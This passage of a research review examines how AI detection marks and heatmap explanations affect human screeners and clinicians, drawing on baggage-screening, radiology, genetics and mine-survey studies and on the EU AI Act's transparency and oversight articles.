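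The system framed 75% of the bombs, but screeners dismissed so many correct alarms that screeners using it detected only about 50% of the bombs in trays and 40% of those in packed bags. They dismissed these alarms even though the researchers had told them how often the system was right. Dismissing alarms is a common reaction to a system that raises many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Screeners also missed 60% of the unframed bombs in trays and 82% of those in packed bags, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm.

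The experiment doesn't prove that interpretation, though it is plausible. A bomb inside a laptop is hard to see, so some of the misses would have happened without any system. No group searched packed bags without frames, and each screener saw only four unframed bombs. The results do show that frames were least effective on the harder images, where screeners most needed help. On those images, they followed fewer correct alarms and found fewer of the bombs that the system had missed.

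A frame can also draw attention to the wrong part of a bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, where 99 professional screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 images. The simulated system framed 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, the wrong alarms were all on harmless bags; for another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame; and for a third, they were split evenly between the two.

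Screeners in the two groups with misplaced frames missed about eight percentage points more knives. Even in the group where every wrong alarm was misplaced, only half of the 32 knife images had a frame. If detection did not fall on the other half, it must have fallen by about 16 points on the images with frames. Detection of guns, which are easier to see, fell less, and bomb detection stayed at 90% or higher in every group. In an earlier experiment that Huegli and colleagues describe, students looking for knives in greyscale images missed most of them when the mark was elsewhere.

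The professional screeners recognised most of the wrong alarms, so misplaced trust in the frames can't explain all the missed knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching after dealing with the frame. An explanation of the alarm might have helped them rule out a bomb more quickly, but it would not have led them to the knife, because the system was built to find explosives and had no information about the knife.

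Misplaced heatmaps could have a similar effect. On mammograms, Grad-CAM's brightest point was often outside the tumour. A radiologist who inspected that point and found nothing might be less likely to search the rest of the breast. But the screener experiments tested only frames, which have sharper edges than heatmaps and may attract the eye more.

### Where people look

Searchers often miss things because they never look at them. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017), readers' gaze never settles on about a third of the nodules they miss in lung cancer screening. Correct marks should reduce such misses, but marks could increase them if people then search the rest of the image less thoroughly.

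Eye-tracking studies disagree about whether people search less thoroughly with AI support. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. On X-rays where the box was correct, they looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the box than without it. They also spent almost five seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. But they always read with boxes first, so practice or haste in the second session may explain some of the difference. In a mammography study that the paper cites, readers with AI support looked longer at lesions and were more accurate, but their gaze covered less of the breast.

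Coverage on correctly marked images also gives little information about what happens to the nodules the AI misses. Matsumoto and colleagues included 24 such nodules, half of them on X-rays with a box in the wrong place. The table gives the number each radiologist found with boxes and then without them. The figures for misplaced boxes follow from the published totals.

| Nodules found, with boxes / without | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
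|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (96) | 80 / 67 | 95 / 79 | 82 / 61 |
| Unmarked, no box on the image (12) | 8 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 7 / 5 |
| Unmarked, box elsewhere (12) | 9 / 7 | 0 / 8 | 6 / 6 |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes most closely. With them, this radiologist found 16 more of the marked nodules but 14 fewer of the unmarked ones, so the total rose only from 95 to 97. The other two radiologists found more of the marked nodules and no fewer of the unmarked ones overall. Three people are too few to show how common either pattern is, but a hospital that looks only at the average over all readers could overlook one who has almost stopped finding what the AI misses.

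### Searching for rare hazards with help

People miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even without AI. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Psychologists have proposed two main reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One is that people give up sooner on each image. Eye-tracking studies have found that they make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target. The other is that people need stronger evidence before they report a target. Needing stronger evidence reduces false alarms as well as hits, so people can miss more hazards while d′ stays the same.

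Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session. Kunar puts the share missed in ordinary work at 30%.

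A detector makes this problem worse for the hazards that it misses. Because it marks most of the hazardous images, hazards are rarer among the unmarked images than in the whole set. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, one bag in 100 held a hazard, but among the bags that the model had passed, only about one in 940 did. A screener searching those bags has good reason to expect nothing.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in experiments. In Kunar's, 100 of 1,000 mammograms contained a cancer, but only 20 of the 695 without a mark did, or just under 3%. In Kunar's earlier work, correct marks helped untrained participants find cancers, but participants missed far more cancers when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance on the marks. In another laboratory experiment that Kunar describes, people looked for a letter T among Ls, and wrong marks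 did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

The baggage experiments therefore probably understate the risk that people will miss unmarked hazards. Prohibited items appeared in roughly two-thirds of the bags in Wang and colleagues' experiment, 24% of the images in the 2025 screener experiment and 12.5% of those in the 2022 one. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm in real work, where prohibited items are rarer.

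### Ways to protect the search

One remedy is to let people search the image before the detector's marks appear. Kunar tested this with students who had no training in reading mammograms. When the marks appeared only after a first search, the students missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. In a separate experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks after their first search. They chose to see them on only 34% of the images, so a hospital that left the choice to its staff might lose most of the detector's benefit.

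Readers may search less thoroughly when they know that the AI's marks will follow. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar describes, such readers covered less of the image in their first search than readers who had no marks at all, possibly because they relied on the AI to catch what they missed. This is compatible with Kunar's own finding, because Kunar compared late marks with early ones, while the eye-tracking study compared late marks with none. Searching first may help readers find more unmarked hazards than they would with immediate marks, but fewer than they would if they expected no help.

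In both of their papers, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that sets off an explosives alarm to a second search, where staff test for traces of explosives or open the bag. Screeners could then no longer dismiss a correct alarm on screen. They would still inspect the images for guns, knives and bombs that the system had missed.

The 2022 results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If the second search found every framed bomb, and screeners found the same share of unframed bombs as before, the detection rate would be 85% for devices in trays (the 75% that were framed plus 40% of the rest) and about 80% for devices in packed bags. When screeners judged the alarms themselves, the rates were 50% and 40%, respectively. Opening a bag could also reveal a knife outside the frame.

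The drawback is that staff would have to search about nine in every 100 harmless bags, most of which the screeners had correctly cleared on screen. Newer scanners that use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional image could soon bring that below five in 100, according to Huegli and colleagues. For bags without a frame, the screener would still have to find any hazard alone.

Simply telling people about a system's weaknesses seems to do little. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave half of their students an account of why the detector might fail, which said it could mistake a harmless object for a weapon of similar shape. These students took longer to report a weapon (1.59 seconds on average, compared with 1.37 for the others) and detected weapons no better. The account was brief and general, so the study doesn't show whether longer training with examples would help.

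Showing people which parts of an image they have already searched seems a more direct way to prevent an incomplete search. Drew and Williams tried this in six experiments with live eye-tracking, hoping that people would return to the areas they had skipped. According to their paper's title, the feedback did not help. Smaller changes to the display may still matter, since *The message matters* (2024) reports that the wording of an AI's recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers.

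Another option is to make hazards seem less rare. Inserted images and covert tests already raise the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. This gives screeners a reason to keep searching, but it guards against the detector's misses only if the software leaves some of the inserted hazards unmarked. If it marks all of them, screeners will learn to treat unmarked bags as safe.

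## Whether the results hold for trained staff in working settings

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from short simulations. Many participants were students or online workers, and even the professionals usually judged a few dozen images at most and knew their answers would not affect a patient or passenger. Explanations could be more or less useful in real work. A radiologist who uses the same model for months may learn when its heatmaps mislead, or may stop looking at them.

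### What researchers have measured in clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI output on medical images. Most were small, and the median number of evaluators was 10. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, taking into account both design and number of evaluators.

The table shows the studies' findings for outcomes they measured directly. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically.

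| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the AI's output | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The trust figures don't help settle the dispute, because people who think explanations merely persuade also expect trust to rise. The figures for diagnostic decisions partly reflect the benefit of the AI itself, so they support explanations less than they seem to. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study as a success, although nearly all the gain came before the neurosurgeons saw a heatmap.

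Only the six safety studies directly tested whether explanations protect against the AI's mistakes, and the largest had 28 clinicians. Both positive results came from displays designed to prevent over-reliance. One showed 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap. In one of the two studies with negative results, 10 clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although some of its predictions were deliberately wrong. The other negative result came from the breast ultrasound study, in which everyone saw the explanations in the same order.

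Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment that they excluded because its researchers had made the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information. Handmade heatmaps may look more convincing than real ones when the AI is wrong, so real heatmaps could still help if their errors are visible.

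The review concludes that similar cases, counterfactual images and medical concepts look more promising than heatmaps. That may be right, but there is little evidence for it. In the strongest study in favour of counterfactual images, the 118 participants were not medical experts. They trusted these images more than heatmaps and found them more satisfying, but this is weak evidence of how a radiologist would use them. Examples also did worse than location marks in two larger experiments, the one with physicians at Johns Hopkins and the one with simulated baggage screening.

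A hospital also cannot rely on its staff's opinion of an explanation. In one of the studies with a low risk of bias, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood the AI's output better than they did.

### Reading the same images twice

Small studies can report large gains from heatmaps without showing that the heatmaps caused them. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 images twice, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter.

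Everyone saw the heatmaps second, so, as in the melanoma studies, some of the gain may come from repetition. The usual remedy is to have half the readers start with the heatmaps, so that the effect of reading again cancels out in the average. For example, if a second reading adds three points and heatmaps add nothing, a study with a fixed order would show a three-point gain from heatmaps. A study with both orders would show a three-point gain in one half and a three-point loss in the other, which average to zero.

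The number of images also makes the result look more certain than it is. An accuracy of 96.7% on 912 images means about 30 errors. The model's test set also had 912 images, from only 24 patients, an average of 38 each. If the radiologists read that set, they could have produced the whole gain by changing their minds about one patient. Their 2,736 judgements would still come from only three people, who may not be typical of radiologists.

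Radiologists could have achieved much the same result by copying the model. It made only seven errors on its test set, so a radiologist who could tell its prediction from the heatmap and always followed it would have been right about 99% of the time. With so few errors, the study also provides almost no evidence on whether heatmaps help radiologists overrule the model when it is wrong.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) avoided the main weakness by using separate groups. The researchers asked 31 medical geneticists to look at photographs of 18 faces and decide whether each person had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists answered first without the AI and then saw its probabilities. For 13 of them, assigned at random, the probabilities came with a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth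 had affected the AI's prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on six of the 18.

| Average change after seeing the AI's output | Probabilities only | Probabilities and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

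The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in both groups, even though the participants were specialists and most had more than ten years of experience.

With explanations, the specialists' confidence, measured on a five-point scale, rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong. Some specialists may therefore have sensed a problem without changing their answer. The differences were small, though, and with groups of 13 and 18 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

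### Whether expertise changes the effect

Physicians outside radiology often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends, when no radiologist is available. They might gain more than radiologists from an explanation, because they have more to learn from being shown where to look. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine.

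Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In half the cases, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist prepared all the advice and placed the arrows, but half the participants read that it came from an AI. Two cases had no usable arrows, so the analysis covers six.

Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists and by 3.4 among radiologists. The radiologists' gain could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the arrows helped them less, because the two gains are fairly close and radiologists had less room to improve. On the hardest case, the arrows seem to have helped radiologists substantially too.

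A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so accuracy and agreement were the same thing. The arrows would have raised the score whether they helped physicians check the diagnosis or only made it more convincing. The researchers wanted to test an ideal case in which the advice almost never fails. They expect their participants would also have followed wrong advice, as physicians in their earlier experiment often did.

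Other experiments suggest that expertise matters more when the model is wrong. In the bird study, mismatched example images helped experts keep more of their own correct answers but made little difference to non-experts. Explanations may therefore pose a dilemma for hospitals, because the physicians who gain most from being shown a correct finding may also be the least able to recognise a wrong one. This remains a conjecture, since no single experiment here shows both effects in the same group of physicians.

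### Whether training could help

Staff could also learn where a particular model tends to fail. Suppose a detector misses 30% of knives seen end-on but only 5% of other knives. A screener who knows this can search unmarked bags for thin, bright lines instead of searching equally for everything. This would help screeners find items the detector missed, which a heatmap usually doesn't highlight.

The attempts described so far were brief and had little success. Students who read that a baggage detector could confuse weapons with similarly shaped objects became slower but no more accurate. Doctors who saw examples of a model's correct and incorrect answers were no better at deciding when to certify it than doctors who saw only heatmaps. Sümer and colleagues gave their explanation group a tutorial on reading the heatmaps, but those specialists still followed the AI's wrong answers about as often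 as the other specialists did.

A few minutes of instruction is a weak test of what someone might learn in months of use. Ud Din and colleagues report that none of their 51 studies examined whether, over time, clinicians became better at judging when to rely on an AI, grew tired of explanations, or lost some of their own skill through using it.

Working with a model teaches people about its errors only if they find out when it was wrong. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm may later see a biopsy result, but a screener who passes a bag with a hidden knife will probably never know, unless the knife was a stored image that the airport had inserted into the scan. Without such feedback, a screener who has used a detector for a year may have seen thousands of its false alarms and almost none of its misses, and may conclude that false alarms are its only errors.

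### Heatmaps in an emergency department

Ud Din and colleagues classify only four of the 51 studies they reviewed as set in working clinics or close to them. They report that in one of these, emergency physicians who saw heatmaps on chest X-rays did not change their diagnoses. The original paper doesn't support this, because its researchers didn't measure whether diagnoses changed.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes the first weeks of a system that two emergency departments in California introduced in March 2020. A model coloured each chest X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia at every point, and physicians could open the coloured version beside the original. Research assistants contacted physicians remotely during their shifts to ask three short questions, and collected 202 responses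 about individual X-rays from 45 physicians.

In 178 responses, physicians agreed that the system was easy to use. In 41, or 20%, they reported that it had contributed to their decisions, and they could name more than one way:

| Contribution | Responses, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Ordering more or fewer tests | 11 |
| Time the patient spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
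| Admitting or discharging the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The heatmap thus contributed to the final diagnosis in about 3% of all responses. Still, several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of it that came back positive, and several said it had helped them see faint signs of pneumonia they had missed. But these are their own accounts, and physicians could decline to answer, so enthusiasts or critics may have been more likely to take part. Nobody checked whether patients treated with the system's help did better than others.

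Ordinary practical problems could explain why the system had little influence. Heatmaps took an average of four minutes to appear, and a busy physician might already have read the X-ray by then. The images carried the label "for investigational use only". In earlier tests, the model had also flagged about 27% of X-rays that lacked the signs it was designed to detect.

The deployment also can't show what an explanation adds to a prediction, because the coloured map was itself the model's prediction, shown point by point, and physicians saw no separate verdict or score. Carlile and colleagues chose the map over a single number because they wanted physicians to judge the map alongside the rest of the patient's condition. Comparing these physicians with others who saw only the number would have tested whether the map helped.

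Two of the other deployments in the review had more favourable results. In one, a system that grades narrowing of the neck arteries on ultrasound improved diagnoses at three centres. In the other, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound images useful in roughly three-quarters of cases. However, the review does not report how much the explanations in the first study added beyond the system's grades, and the second study's result reflects clinicians' opinions, not whether their decisions improved.

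Larger trials in ordinary clinical work are possible, as MASAI showed, but its radiologists saw scores and marks, not reasons.

### Searching for mines in Ukraine

Norwegian People's Aid compared two of its survey teams over six weeks in August and September 2025. One team's analysts saw the software's red boxes around suspected munitions, and the other team analysed its drone photographs by hand. Htut did not test explanations of why the software marked an item, so the study covers only location cues.

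Both teams tried to identify "confirmed hazardous areas", which are areas where surveyors have direct evidence of explosives, such as a visible mine.

| | Team without AI | Team with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Villages or other sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Total working time (person-hours) | 323.5 | 326 |
| Time flying drones (person-hours) | 13.5 | 27 |
| Time analysing drone images (person-hours) | 44.5 | 46 |
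| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Total size of those areas | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
| Share of the surveyed land | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Explosive items found on disposal call-outs | 23 in 13 call-outs | 31 in 4 call-outs |

Each team spent about 162 person-hours per hazardous area it identified, so the software did not make the survey faster. But the team with AI identified about twice as much hazardous land per person-hour, which Htut interprets as greater efficiency. Htut also treats the larger share of surveyed land as a sign of greater accuracy.

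Neither interpretation is reliable, because the teams worked at different sites. Norwegian People's Aid assigned the sites at random, but with only 15 sites, one team could easily have received more heavily mined land. Each total also comes from just two hazardous areas, so a single large minefield could explain the difference.

The size of the marked areas is a doubtful measure of accuracy, because a team that drew its boundaries too wide would score better. A proper test would require knowing where the mines were. Clearance teams will eventually find the mines inside the marked areas, but a mine outside them that both the software and the analyst missed may stay hidden until someone steps on it.

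The working hours suggest that AI may have sped up the analysis. The team with AI spent twice as long flying drones as the other team but needed almost the same time to analyse the images. If both teams took about as many photographs per hour of flying, the software roughly halved the analysis time per photograph. Htut does not report how many photographs each team took, so this is only a possibility. Boxes would be expected to save time because they spare the analyst some of the search. The extra flying might also explain why the team with AI documented more hazardous land.

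The organisation's longer records look more impressive but may overstate the software's benefit. Over about a year, its teams used the software on 13.4% of survey sites, which accounted for 76.4% of the hazardous land they identified. But the records sometimes count the same land twice, once when a survey team used the software and again when a clearance team did. In September 2024, the area recorded with the software's help was larger than all the hazardous land that survey teams identified that month. Teams may also have used the software mostly where they already expected to find mines, in which case the large share would reflect their choice of sites more than the software's ability.

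### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date matters most for software that reads medical scans.

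Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that describe its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.

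Neither article requires an explanation with every output. Both mention tools that help people interpret or explain an output, but a developer could comply without a heatmap if users could interpret the output properly another way.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to explanation. Someone whom a decision significantly harms can ask the responsible organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the role AI played in it. This right covers most of the uses in Annex III, but not medical devices that count as high-risk only because of product safety law. Because it concerns the organisation's decision, it doesn't oblige anyone to show an inspector what the model computed.

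The Act affects airport scanners less directly. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules for aviation security equipment.

A hospital that adds heatmaps to satisfy Article 14 would still have to find out whether its staff can recognise and override the model's errors. Ud Din and colleagues warn regulators that the evidence does not support assuming that any explanation makes clinical AI safer.
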